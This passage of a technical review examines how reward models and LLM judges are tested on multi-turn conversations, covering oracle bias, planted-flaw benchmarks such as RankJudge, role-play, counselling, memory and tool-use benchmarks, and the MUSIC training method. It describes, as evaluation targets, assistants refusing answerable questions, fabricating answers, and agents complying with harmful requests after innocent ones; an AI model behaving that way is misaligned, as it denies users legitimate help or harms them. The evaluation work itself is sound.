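Length can also influence an oracle's scores without causing any obvious mistake. In *DistressBench*, longer replies to the same user tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.43. Some of this is legitimate, because useful content, such as a list of crisis services, takes up space. But agreement with this oracle would overstate the quality of a reward model that simply favored longer replies.

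An oracle may also favour models from the same company. Rein and colleagues checked for this by removing from the panel any judge made by the same company as the chatbot under test. After adjusting for the fact that removing a lenient judge lowers every chatbot's scores, they found no material advantage for any company's models. This is reassuring for yes-or-no criteria, but it may not apply to broader judgements.

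#### Circular tests

The greatest risk is that the reward model was trained on the oracle's labels. Developers often use a strong language model to label a reward model's training pairs. If the same model, or a closely related one, also supplies the test labels, the test counts the reward model as correct when it repeats the labeling model's mistakes. The extreme case is the earlier example in which two judges agreed on 100% of pairs while both were wrong on 20%.

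Circularity can also arise when the test questions are chosen, before anyone grades a reply. Hazra and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to decide which student questions to keep. GPT-5.2 was then one of three judges of the tutors' replies, some of which came from GPT-5-mini, a model from the same company. The other two judges could outvote GPT-5.2 on the replies, but they weren't used to select the questions.

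People can detect these problems by labeling a random sample without seeing the model's answers. Two hundred pairs are enough to measure agreement to within about 6 percentage points. The sample should include conversations of every length in the test, because an oracle that is accurate on two turns may not be on ten.

An ambiguous task may have more than one defensible answer, so even a perfect judge cannot label it reliably. Scale AI later revised 54 tasks in its MultiChallenge benchmark to reduce ambiguity.

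### Planted flaws

A tester can avoid asking anyone which conversation is better by making one of them worse on purpose. *RankJudge* does this on a large scale. It produces pairs of conversations about a document, and in each pair one conversation has a single flaw in a single turn. The process has five steps:

1. A program picks a document, a flaw, a style of user and the turn in which the flaw will appear. The documents are machine-learning papers, biomedical research and company filings. The users include sceptical, misinformed and vague ones.
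2. GPT-5.5 writes an outline of each conversation, with the user's question and the relevant part of the document for every turn.
3. GPT-5.5 checks that the outlines make sense and match the intended flaw. Of 1,200 pairs, 1,194 passed.
4. GPT-5.5 writes both conversations separately, then checks that one has no clear flaw and the other has only the intended one, in the intended turn. This left 1,031 pairs.
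5. GPT-5.5 breaks every reply into individual claims and checks them against the document. Only the flawed reply may contain an unsupported claim. This left 821 pairs.

The better conversation puts the assistant in a position similar to the one in the flawed conversation. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, the user in the better conversation also asks something the document doesn't cover, and the assistant says so. Otherwise a judge could find the flawed conversation just by looking for an unanswerable question.

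There are seven types of flaw. The last column counts the pairs that remained after some further filtering.

| Flaw | What the assistant does | Pairs generated | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts its own earlier, correct claim | 132 | 88 |
| Forgotten instruction | Breaks an instruction from early in the conversation | 147 | 79 |
| Evasion | Sounds informative but avoids the main question | 165 | 108 |
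| Disorganised answer | Buries the answer among other details | 174 | 30 |
| Fabricated answer | Invents something the document doesn't contain | 180 | 104 |
| No clarification | Guesses what an ambiguous question means | 231 | 103 |
| Unnecessary refusal | Says it can't answer when the document has the answer | 171 | 140 |

Only the first two flaws, self-contradictions and forgotten instructions, always depend on earlier turns, and they make up 167 of the 652 pairs kept (26%). A judge could often detect the other five from one question, one reply and the document, so a good overall score is weak evidence that it can use the history. To measure that ability, a tester should report scores on the first two flaws separately.

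#### From 821 pairs to 652

Further filtering used the results of the judges under test. *RankJudge* ran 21 language models on the pairs and dropped 118 that all of them judged correctly or all judged incorrectly, because such pairs don't help to rank judges. It dropped another 17 after a human audit, then the 34 that the judges found hardest, about 5% of the remaining pairs.

These choices suit a ranking of those 21 judges, but they make the 652 pairs a poor basis for estimating how often a reward model is right. If a reward model gets 70% of the 703 pairs on which the judges differed right, and all of the 118 others, its accuracy over all 821 is 74%. A tester who wants a figure to compare with accuracy on single replies should start from the 821 and remove only pairs with faulty labels.

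The audit covered 120 of the 703 pairs and found problems in 17, or 14%. Some of these problems, such as a flaw that could belong to two types or that appeared in the wrong turn, would not affect a reward model that only has to pick the better conversation. So the share of audited pairs with the wrong conversation marked as better may be well below 14%.

The audit has weaknesses of its own. Only one person checked each pair, so agreement between auditors can't be measured. The paper describes the 120 pairs as a random sample in one place, and in another as coming from the pairs most likely to have bad labels. The auditors could also see the intended label and every judge's answer, and were told to skim pairs where the judges agreed with the label. They found most of the problems among the hardest pairs, but they also checked those pairs most carefully.

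A second experiment supports the same conclusion but doesn't settle it. The team trained one copy of a small language model on 100 of the hardest pairs, and two other copies on 100 pairs each from two easier groups. The copy trained on the easiest group scored more than twice as high as the one trained on the hardest. Bad labels could explain the gap, but a small model may also learn less from difficult examples even when their labels are correct.

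#### The 21 judges

A judge gets a pair right only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. In a three-turn conversation, guessing would succeed once in 42 tries. *RankJudge* rates the judges with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used to train reward models, treating each pair as an opponent that the judge beats or loses to. A 400-point increase in a judge's rating multiplies its odds of getting a given pair right by ten.

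Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959 points, GPT-5.5 second with 1,867 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b last with 762. Weaker judges labelled far too many flaws "evasion". Missing clarifications and disorganised answers were the hardest flaws to identify, while fabricated answers and unnecessary refusals were the easiest. The same judge could therefore score very differently on two test sets with different mixtures of flaws.

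GPT-5.5 had also written and checked all the conversations. To see whether this had helped it, the team had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set. On that set, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was first both times.

The exact places are uncertain, because the second ranking used only 107 pairs and 53 points separated the third-place judge from the seventh in the first. But both writers moved in the direction one would expect if writing the test gave them an advantage.

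*RankJudge* calls this self-preference. It probably arises because a model detects a flaw more easily when it matches the model's own concept of that flaw. The model can't simply be favouring its own text, since the same model wrote both conversations in every pair. A reward model trained on GPT-5.5's preferences might have a similar advantage on pairs written by GPT-5.5, so a tester should use pairs written by at least two models.

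#### What planted flaws miss

In these pairs, one conversation has a single clear fault and the other has none. Real conversations usually have several small faults, and people may disagree about which are worse. So a reward model could detect every planted contradiction and still be poor at choosing between two conversations that are both fairly good.

Some faults don't belong to any one turn, such as the counsellor's repeated "Okay", or taking ten turns on a task that needed only three. A method that puts one flaw in one turn leaves these out.

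Subtle faults are also hard to plant. Of the 174 pairs with a disorganised answer, 130 failed the second check, mostly because the answer was still too clear. When GPT-5.5 made the answer worse, it tended to drop or distort facts, which turned the flaw into a different one. The surviving pairs are those where the same model, GPT-5.5, could write the flaw and then recognise it. Either conversation in a pair can still contain faults that GPT-5.5 doesn't notice.

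Length may also reveal which conversation is better. The outlines require the flawed reply to be about as long as the other replies, but they don't require the two conversations to match in length. In the one pair that the paper prints in full, the assistant's replies in the better conversation are about 50% longer in total. One example doesn't establish a pattern, but a tester can check for one by counting how often the longer conversation is the better one. If it is 70% of the time, a reward model that scores 70% may have learned only to favor length.

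#### Using them on a scalar reward model

A scalar reward model gives one number per conversation, and that number doesn't identify the flawed turn or the type of flaw. The tester can only check whether the model scores the better conversation higher. This raises the accuracy of random guessing from about 2% to 50% and gives credit for right choices made for the wrong reasons. On one finance pair, 17 of the 21 judges picked the better conversation, but only 13 of those 17 also found the flawed turn.

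In the *RankJudge* experiment closest to a scalar reward model's task, the judges scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10, using 100 of the pairs. The resulting ranking of judges was similar to the main one but far from identical, with a correlation of 0.81. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the better conversation in a pair more than 4 points above the other, while the three weakest judges scored it less than 1 point higher. The task was still easier than a scalar reward model's, because the prompt described all seven flaws.

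A tester would learn more about a scalar reward model by replacing one good reply in a conversation with a flawed version and leaving everything else the same, instead of writing two separate conversations. *RankJudge* avoids such pairs because a judge given both conversations could simply look for the difference. A scalar reward model can't do that because it scores one conversation at a time. If its score doesn't fall when the tester adds the flaw, it has missed the flaw, and no other difference between the conversations can explain the result.

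The flawed reply should come last in some of these pairs. When it comes earlier, the later replies have to make sense after both versions of it, or the edit will create a second flaw.

### An order for choosing labels

Planted flaws are the best starting point for most tests of whether a reward model uses the conversation history, because they are cheap to make and the tester knows what is wrong with each conversation. Most of the flaws should be noticeable only to someone who has read the earlier turns, such as forgetting an allergy the user mentioned. Each flawed conversation is paired with one that has no planted flaw. Before using the pairs, the tester should show about 200 of them to two people who don't know where the flaws are and ask which conversation in each pair is better. If they often choose the flawed one, either the flaws are too slight or the conversations without planted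 flaws have other faults.

Human labels are the next choice for qualities that are hard to plant. It is safest to ask labellers specific questions about the final reply and give them written rules for what counts and whether earlier replies can earn credit. At least two people should label a sample independently. If they often disagree, better instructions are likely to help more than extra labellers.

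LLM judges can then extend those labels to a larger set if they agree with the human labelers on the sample about as well as the labelers agree with each other. The judges should be unrelated to the reward model, the reference policy, and the model that planted the flaws.

Preferences between whole conversations should come last because they are the hardest labels to check, though they may be closest to what users want. Users are the best source of these labels, and asking some of them again a few weeks later will show how stable their choices are. If they make the same choice only 60% of the time, the noise formula implies that even a reward model that predicted their underlying preferences perfectly would match about 72% of the original labels.

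## Checking the result against other conversation benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested ten small reward models on 20 question sets. If reward models generally fail on conversations, near-chance scores should also appear with other data and newer models. On other benchmarks, such scores appear mostly among older reward models. Newer ones usually beat chance, but often get only 60 to 75% of pairs right. None of the benchmarks below shows that the pairs are hard because of the number of turns.

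These benchmarks cover role play, counselling, records of long dialogues, and assistants that use software tools. None of them repeats the two-turn test, so each is only an indirect check.

### Reasons for a score below 50%

When a reward model ranks only 45% of pairs correctly, a tester has to rule out several more ordinary explanations before concluding that the model tends to score the worse reply higher.

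The simplest explanation is a small sample. A model that guesses on n pairs will score within about 1.96 × √(0.25/n) of 50% about 95% of the time. That margin is 14 percentage points with 50 pairs, 10 with 100 and 4.4 with 500.

Unreadable answers can also lower an LLM judge's score, as they did in the tests on long documents. If they count as errors, the judge scores (1 − f) × a, where f is the share of its answers that are unreadable and a is its accuracy on the rest. A judge with 40% unreadable answers and 80% accuracy on the rest would score 48%.

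LLM judges often favour whichever reply comes first, so testers show them each pair in both orders. If testers average the two results, guessing earns 50%. If they give credit only when the judge is right both times, guessing earns 25%, and a judge that always picks the first reply scores zero. When a judge scores s under this strict rule, its average accuracy over the two orders could be anywhere from s to (1 + s)/2.

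Scalar reward models avoid the last two problems because they rate each item separately. This makes a low benchmark score easier to interpret for a scalar reward model than for an LLM judge, although ties and wrong labels can still affect it.

### Role play

Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, tested reward models on conversations in which the assistant plays a character, such as Harry Potter. Their benchmark, RoleRMBench, uses pairs of final replies, so random guessing would score 50%.

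One of the pairs' seven categories is multi-turn coherence, meaning that the character remembers earlier turns and doesn't contradict them. Ding and colleagues don't state how many pairs each category has, but the published percentages fit 63 pairs for multi-turn coherence and 431 in total. With those counts, a model guessing at random would score between about 38% and 62% on multi-turn coherence and 45% and 55% on the whole benchmark.

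The table shows nine of the 17 open reward models they tested.

| Reward model | Multi-turn coherence | Average of seven categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM-RB2 | 71.4% | 70.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 61.9% | 58.5% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 58.7% | 47.4% |
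| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 49.2% | 47.2% |

On multi-turn coherence alone, eight of the 17 models scored higher than guessing could plausibly explain. Several of the other nine scored around 60%, which would probably be enough to rule out guessing on a larger test. Only OffsetBias scored below 50%, with 31 of 63 pairs right, so no model appeared to prefer incoherent replies.

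The average over all seven categories is better evidence because it covers 431 pairs. On that average, the last four models in the table are still indistinguishable from guessing. This is the clearest repeat of the near-chance result, and these scalar reward models are newer than most of the ones Chen and colleagues tested.

OffsetBias also got 32% right on following instructions, which fits 16 of 50 pairs. Random guessing would produce a score that low less than 1% of the time. But the four near-chance models have 28 scores across the seven categories, and if all four were guessing, at least one score would be that low about a fifth of the time. One low category score is therefore weak evidence that a model's preferences are reversed.

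#### Turns or role play?

Multi-turn coherence ranked in the middle of the seven categories for difficulty. Averaged over the 17 models, accuracy was 57% on staying in character, 60% on storytelling, 61% on being engaging, 62% on multi-turn coherence, 63% on following instructions, 64% on changes of scene and 65% on safety. If keeping track of earlier turns were the main problem, multi-turn coherence should have had the lowest accuracy or close to it.

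The comparison is limited because the pairs in every category come with a dialogue, so a weakness in reading dialogue could lower all seven scores together. Ding and colleagues could test for this by deleting the dialogue histories and scoring the pairs again.

Noisy labels probably don't explain the low scores. Three people with at least a master's degree in language processing compared every pair, and they kept a pair only if one reply was better in some respect and no worse in any other. In one batch of 1,000 candidate pairs, only 172 passed both this check and an earlier automatic filter. People find it fairly easy to agree on the remaining pairs. RoleRM, a reward model that Ding and colleagues trained for role play, got 82.5% of the multi-turn pairs right, so a model can learn to rank them.

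Style is a more plausible explanation. According to Ding and colleagues, the better replies came from dialogue that people wrote for novels, films and television, while language models wrote the worse ones. People disagreed about 14.2% of these original pairs. After the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 reworded the human-written replies to match the style of the others, disagreement fell to 2.8%. If some difference in style remained, a reward model that scores typical chatbot prose higher would do worse on the benchmark for a reason unrelated to the dialogue having multiple turns.

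#### Older and newer models

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 53.5%, and the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.2%. Both come from the same developer and are built from Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference is probably due to how the reward models were trained. A small scalar model therefore doesn't have to score near chance on role-play conversations.

Even the best open reward models are not yet reliable on dialogue. Ding and colleagues report that the strongest ones score roughly 10 to 15 points lower on dialogue than on factual or safety benchmarks.

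LLM judges did no better overall. GPT-5-mini had the highest multi-turn score of the general models, 73.0%, but it got only two more pairs right than Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Ding and colleagues tried two prompts on each LLM judge and reported the better result, which gave the judges a small advantage over the scalar models.

### Counselling

Results on counselling suggest that long dialogues alone aren't enough to make reward models unreliable. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on replies in long counselling dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy, some spanning several sessions. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B got 83.7% of pairs right, 14 points more than on multi-turn coherence in role play. InternLM2-7B-Reward got 79.7%, and a Skywork model with only 0.6 billion parameters got 76.0%.

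The same models did worse when they had to pick the best reply from a larger set, though some drop is expected. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B picked the best reply 60.9% of the time.

These results show that several scalar reward models can give useful scores to replies in very long dialogues. They don't show that the models use the history well, because a counsellor's reply can be obviously cold or unhelpful even to someone who hasn't read the earlier sessions.

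### Records of long dialogues

Some chatbots keep notes on a conversation and update them as the user says more, instead of rereading the entire conversation before each reply. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges can tell good notes from bad ones. Each item has an original text of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, two sets of notes, and the answer that each set led to. The judge has to pick the better set.

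Of the 2,400 pairs, 800 concern dialogues, some hundreds of turns long. Tang and colleagues made the worse notes in each of these pairs by skipping some of the updates, rather than having people label the pairs. The skipped updates led to a wrong answer in some pairs, but in others both sets of notes led to the right one.

The random baseline is 50%, and with 800 pairs a guessing judge would score between about 46.5% and 53.5%.

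| LLM judge | Dialogue | Long-form writing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.3% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.1% | 79.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 56.8% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.0% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6% | 44.4% |

Five of the 13 judges scored clearly below the range expected from guessing on dialogue. Tang and colleagues counted unreadable answers as errors, which could explain these low scores, so they may not be a stronger example of the below-chance finding. If Qwen2.5-7B gave an unreadable answer 37% of the time and guessed the rest of the time, it would score 31.5%, almost the same as its actual 31.6%.

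A second test fits the same explanation. When Tang and colleagues swapped the order of the two sets of notes, Qwen2.5-7B made the same choice in only 21.9% of the dialogue pairs. A judge that preferred worse notes would usually repeat its wrong choice after the swap, while one that gave unreadable answers 37% of the time and guessed the rest of the time would repeat its choice in about 20% of pairs. Position bias may also have played a part, but the low score is not evidence that the model's preferences are reversed.

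Another low result may come from the labels. Even the two strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.5 (45.9%) and Gemini 3 Pro (45.3%), were at chance on 159 pairs where a system called Mem0 wrote both sets of notes and both led to the right answer. In one published example, the notes labelled better record only that a man enjoys reading books, while those labelled worse quote his fuller statement. The benchmark's criteria favour short notes, but a judge that picked the fuller version would not be obviously wrong.

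With another system, A-Mem, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84.3% on pairs in which the worse notes had led to a wrong answer and 70.6% on pairs in which both answers were right. The published column headings are the other way round, but the percentages fit the stated numbers of pairs only if the headings are swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore did better with both systems when the worse notes had led to a wrong answer, which suggests that the benchmark partly measures whether a judge can recognise a wrong answer.

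The 19-point gap between dialogue and long-form writing for Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue either, because the worse text in the writing task usually broke an explicit instruction, which is easier to check than a missing update in a long set of notes. Length had a large effect on some judges. Across all tasks, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 65.4% on texts of 8,000 tokens to 35.8% at 128,000, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell only from 70.9% to 68.8%.

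Like *RankJudge*, this benchmark tested no scalar reward models. Its shortest texts are also much longer than a typical two-turn conversation, so it has little bearing on Chen and colleagues' result.

### Planning with tools

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, such as a flight search. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built Plan-RewardBench from complete logs of such tasks, which contain the user's messages, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the tools' outputs.

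Plan-RewardBench is the closest of these benchmarks to the two-turn test in how it pairs conversations. Both conversations in a pair have the same user messages, but the agent's messages can differ from the start. A scalar reward model therefore has to score two conversations with different histories, which its training doesn't prepare it for.

The benchmark has 1,171 pairs. A panel of LLM judges scored the logs, and a judge then checked the pairs and removed those whose order was doubtful. Two people independently compared 291 of the pairs, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across task types. Wang and colleagues don't report how often these two people agreed with the panel's labels, so the audit shows that people can judge such pairs consistently, but not how many labels are wrong.

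#### One request or several

Part of the benchmark compares planning tasks that have one user request with those that have several. The table gives the average accuracy of the six scalar reward models and the approximate input length.

| | One request | Several requests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69.7% (1,200 tokens) | 67.7% (3,400 tokens) |
| Hard | 68.1% (4,300 tokens) | 59.4% (6,500 tokens) |

Extra requests made almost no difference to accuracy on the easy tasks. On the hard tasks, accuracy was about 9 points lower with several requests than with one, but the inputs were also about 50% longer and the tasks were different. The group of hard tasks with several requests has only 73 pairs, so for a single model a 9-point gap is little more than one standard error. Easy tasks with several requests and hard tasks with one are closer in length, and their average accuracies are nearly equal.

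Five of the six scalar models did better than guessing on the easy tasks with several requests. On the hard ones, only InternLM2-7B-Reward (66.2%) and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (65.0%) clearly did. The sixth model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, scored close to 50% on most kinds of task, including hard tasks with one request (44.9%), so its weak results are evidently not specific to conversations.

LLM judges could be just as weak as reward models. GPT-5 scored 83.9% on easy tasks with one request but 45.8% on hard tasks with several. The lower score is based on 73 pairs and is consistent with guessing.

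Wang and colleagues also broke down the results by number of turns. Their count must include the agent's steps between user messages, because tasks with only one request average 7 to 14 turns. Scalar models got 56.8% right on logs with up to five turns, 64.8% on logs with 16 to 20, and 52.0% on logs with more than 30. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as logs get longer, and the mix of tasks changes with length, so the low figure for the longest logs could have several causes.

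#### Mistakes that resemble conversational ones

Some of the errors would matter in any conversation. When a user changed a request halfway through, weaker judges often preferred an agent that had completed the original plan. In the dinner example, this would be like rewarding a well-organised menu that ignores a guest's allergy the user mentioned late.

Judges could also overlook a serious mistake after a run of helpful turns. In 51 pairs about refusing harmful requests, some users made several innocent requests before a harmful one, and judges often failed to penalise an agent that then complied. All six scalar models scored between 49.0% and 58.5% on these pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing on a sample this small. GPT-5 scored 84.8%, so the pairs are possible to judge.

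#### A check that needs no preference labels

Wang and colleagues also used reward models to choose among four attempts by one agent at tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where software checks the outcome. On tasks with several user requests, choosing at random scored 48.5, and always choosing the best attempt would have scored 59.4. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 50.8, achieving about 21% of the possible gain over random choice. The best LLM judge, Qwen-Plus, scored 53.8, achieving 49%.

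Across the whole leaderboard, Skywork-Reward-V2 achieved a modest 23% of the possible gain, almost the same as on tasks with several requests. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on an LLM to judge which log is better.

### Individual tool calls

*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) builds a different test, TRBench-BFCL, out of BFCL tasks. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect set of tool calls for the same turn, and automatic checks determined which was correct. There are 2,983 pairs, and the percentages for the multi-turn group are consistent with it containing 495 of them.

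InternLM2-7B-Reward got 61.2% of the multi-turn pairs right and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 got 59.8%. Guessing would give between about 46% and 54%, so both beat chance. The Skywork model is one of the four that were indistinguishable from guessing on role play, but it can evidently make some use of a multi-turn history on some tasks.

Its results also show that a single comparison between single-turn and multi-turn items can mislead. Its multi-turn score of 59.8% is far below its scores on two groups of single-turn tasks (83.2% and 92.4%) but close to its scores on two others (59.9% and 62.5%), so the extra turns may not be what lowered it.

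LLM judges appear to do much worse on the multi-turn pairs. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 41.0%, but Li, Tu and colleagues used the strict rule, which requires a judge to be right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25% rather than 50%. Claude 4 Sonnet's average accuracy over the two orders could have been anywhere from 41.0% to 70.5%, and both scalar models' scores fall within that range. Li, Tu and colleagues suggest that scalar reward models may generalise better to tool use than LLM judges without special training, but these scores aren't enough to establish that.

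#### How far tool use resembles conversation

A user booking a trip through an agent may add a condition, change a date or refer to an earlier answer, just as in ordinary chat. The tool-use results are relevant to conversations in this respect, because a reward model scoring the agent also has to connect messages that are far apart.

However, much of the evidence in a log is more explicit, such as an error message from a tool or a flight number in the agent's answer that doesn't match the search results. Scalar models did relatively well on tasks that involved recovering from such errors, where Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B got 75.4% of pairs right. There is no equally explicit sign when a counsellor repeats the same opening or an assistant gives correct but tactless advice. Good results on tool use are therefore weak evidence that a reward model can judge the tone or usefulness of a conversation.

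### The same models on different conversations

Several reward models appear in more than one of these benchmarks. Random guessing would score 50% in every column below, and a dash marks a missing result.

| Reward model | Role play, multi-turn coherence | Counselling | Planning, several requests (easy / hard) | Multi-turn tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.8% | 83.7% | 70.6% / 61.4% | – |
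| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 73.1% | 73.9% / 61.4% | – |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 63.5% | 79.7% | 63.8% / 66.2% | 61.2% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 61.9% | – | 70.3% / 65.0% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 50.8% | – | – | 59.8% |

The first three models score above 60% on every subject, but their scores vary by up to 22 points between subjects. Their order also changes, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B the best of the three on easy planning tasks and the worst on counselling. Ziya-7B's rank also changed between the two tests by Chen and colleagues. A developer who needs a reward model for one kind of conversation should test it on that kind.

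The main gap in the evidence is everyday chat. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) introduces Daily-MTD, a set of 600 human-labeled dialogues about daily life, which is closer to ordinary use than role play or tool calls. Testing current scalar models on data like this, with whole conversations that differ in their earlier replies, would check the two-turn result much more directly.

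| Benchmark | What it supports | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| RoleRMBench | Some scalar reward models are near chance on role-play dialogues, and newer ones do better | That extra turns cause the low scores, or that any model reliably prefers worse replies |
| *PRMB* | Several scalar models rank replies in long counselling dialogues well above chance | That they need or use the earlier sessions to do so |
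| MemoryRewardBench | Many LLM judges are unreliable on notes about very long dialogues | Anything about scalar models, or that scores below 50% reflect reversed preferences |
| Plan-RewardBench | Most of the scalar models tested can compare logs with different histories on easier tasks | Whether turns, length or harder tasks lower accuracy on the rest |
| TRBench-BFCL | Two scalar models beat chance on multi-turn tool calls | That scalar models are better than LLM judges, or that either can judge ordinary conversation |

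## Improving a reward model on conversations and checking the gain

Newer reward models beat chance on most kinds of conversation but still rank many pairs wrongly, perhaps partly because of their training data. Li and colleagues describe several widely used preference sets as mostly single-turn pairs and final-reply pairs, including the Anthropic data that Chen and colleagues used to train five of their ten models. Li and colleagues give no counts. A plausible reason these pairs dominate is that comparing two long conversations takes a labeller much longer than comparing two replies.

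Both conversations in a final-reply pair share the same history, so whatever the history adds to the score cancels out, and training on these pairs doesn't teach a reward model how to compare two histories. The obvious remedy is to add pairs whose earlier replies also differ.

### Planting a fault in every turn

MUSIC, the method that Li and colleagues propose, produces such pairs without human labellers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro plays both the user and the assistant:

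1. A program picks a conversation of up to five turns from an existing preference set and keeps a random number of its opening turns.
2. It makes two copies of this opening. In each copy, the simulated user reads the conversation so far and writes the next message.
3. In the first copy, the simulated assistant answers the message normally.
4. In the second copy, the assistant turns the message into a related but different request. It then writes a good answer to the new request that is a poor answer to the real one. Only the answer goes into the conversation.
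5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to five turns. The first copy becomes the preferred conversation and the second the rejected one.

Suppose the user planning a dinner asks for a main course that will keep overnight. In the second copy, the assistant might change this to a main course that takes under half an hour, and give a clear recipe for seared fish. The recipe is good, but the user can't make it the day before.

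Every planted fault is of this one kind, and a reader can often spot it from a single message and its reply, so a reward model could learn a lot from these pairs without learning to use the history. The method doesn't specifically produce faults such as a forgotten allergy or a contradiction.

The simulated user may also reveal which replies are poor by complaining about them, with something like "that isn't what I asked for". The reward model could then learn to detect complaints instead of judging the replies. Li and colleagues don't report checking for this, for example by blanking out the assistant's replies.

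Another cheap way to make pairs is to have a strong model write the preferred replies and a weak one write the rejected replies. Graf and colleagues trained a language model on conversations using pairs from GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and again using pairs from a large and a small Qwen 3 model. These pairs could also train a reward model, but it might learn to recognise GPT-4.1's style instead of better replies. MUSIC reduces this risk by using the same model to write both replies.

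### What the MUSIC experiment measured

Li and colleagues built two scalar reward models from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They trained the first on about 73,000 pairs from Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2, a set that other developers have used to train several strong reward models. The second used the same pairs plus about 31,000 MUSIC pairs.

The main test used 1,000 opening prompts sampled from Anthropic's preference data and from UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct played the assistant. At each of three turns, the assistant wrote two, four or eight replies, and the conversation continued from the one the reward model scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the finished conversations in pairs, once in each order.

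It preferred the conversations guided by the MUSIC-trained model on both sets of prompts, and the gap generally widened when there were more replies to choose from. Conversations guided by either reward model clearly beat those in which the assistant wrote one reply per turn, always choosing the most likely next word. Li and colleagues show the win rates only in a graph.

At each turn of the test, all the candidate replies follow the same history, so the reward model only has to pick the next reply. It never has to compare two conversations with different histories, as the models did in the two-turn test by Chen and colleagues. The test therefore doesn't measure the ability that MUSIC is meant to teach, but the result is evidence that MUSIC improves the choice of replies within a short conversation.

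Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote both sides of the added pairs, played the user in the test and judged the result, and no person checked its verdicts. As judge, it was told to favour the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the user's questions, which is exactly what the planted faults violate. The MUSIC-trained model may have learned to prefer the kind of conversation Gemini rates highly, which people may or may not prefer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that both the data and the test depend on language models, and suggest human evaluation as future work.

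The single-turn results don't have this problem, because *RewardBench* has its own labels.

| *RewardBench* section | Original pairs only | With MUSIC pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Chat with trick questions | 83.8% | 85.1% |
| Safety | 88.4% | 89.7% |
| Reasoning | 78.6% | 82.5% |
| Average | 85.7% | 87.2% |

The added conversations evidently didn't make the reward model worse on single turns. More than 60% of the gain comes from reasoning, which MUSIC doesn't target. Li and colleagues suggest that coherent dialogues may help a reward model judge reasoning steps. The gain on trick questions is less surprising, because that section includes pairs in which the worse reply answers a closely related but different instruction. MUSIC introduces the same fault.

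More data may also explain some of the improvement. Both models trained for 2,500 steps on 64 pairs at a time, or 160,000 examples each. The first model trained on each of its pairs about 2.2 times, while the second trained on a more varied set about 1.5 times. A third model with 31,000 extra final-reply pairs, made by the same method, would show whether the benefit comes from spreading the faults over several turns. Without that comparison, the experiment supports adding MUSIC pairs but doesn't show that they help for this reason.

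### Human rankings for role play

Ding and colleagues improved a reward model on dialogue using only comparisons between final replies that follow the same conversation history. To build the training data for the model, RoleRM, they generated five replies to each message in a role-play conversation and had trained annotators rank them.

A ranking of five replies can be turned into training pairs in three ways. Comparing only neighbours in the ranking gives four pairs, comparing the best and the worst with all the others gives seven, and comparing every reply with every other gives ten. Training on neighbours did not reach a stable result, probably because neighbouring replies differ little and people often disagree about their order. The other two methods worked better, although accuracy fluctuated or fell after an initial rise.

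Ding and colleagues made training more stable by filtering out uncertain rankings with a majority vote and a second check. Several experts then reviewed the uncertain cases and confirmed only the best and worst replies, since even experienced people found it hard to rank all five. Adding these cases back improved the results again. The final model was also trained on public role-play dialogues and three general preference sets, including the Skywork set that Li and colleagues used.

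RoleRM got 82.5% of the multi-turn coherence pairs right on RoleRMBench, compared with 71.4% for the best public reward model. It averaged 88.3% over the seven categories, and the best public average was 70.6%. The gap in the averages is far too large to be due to chance, but the coherence gap is much less certain because it comes to about seven of 63 pairs.

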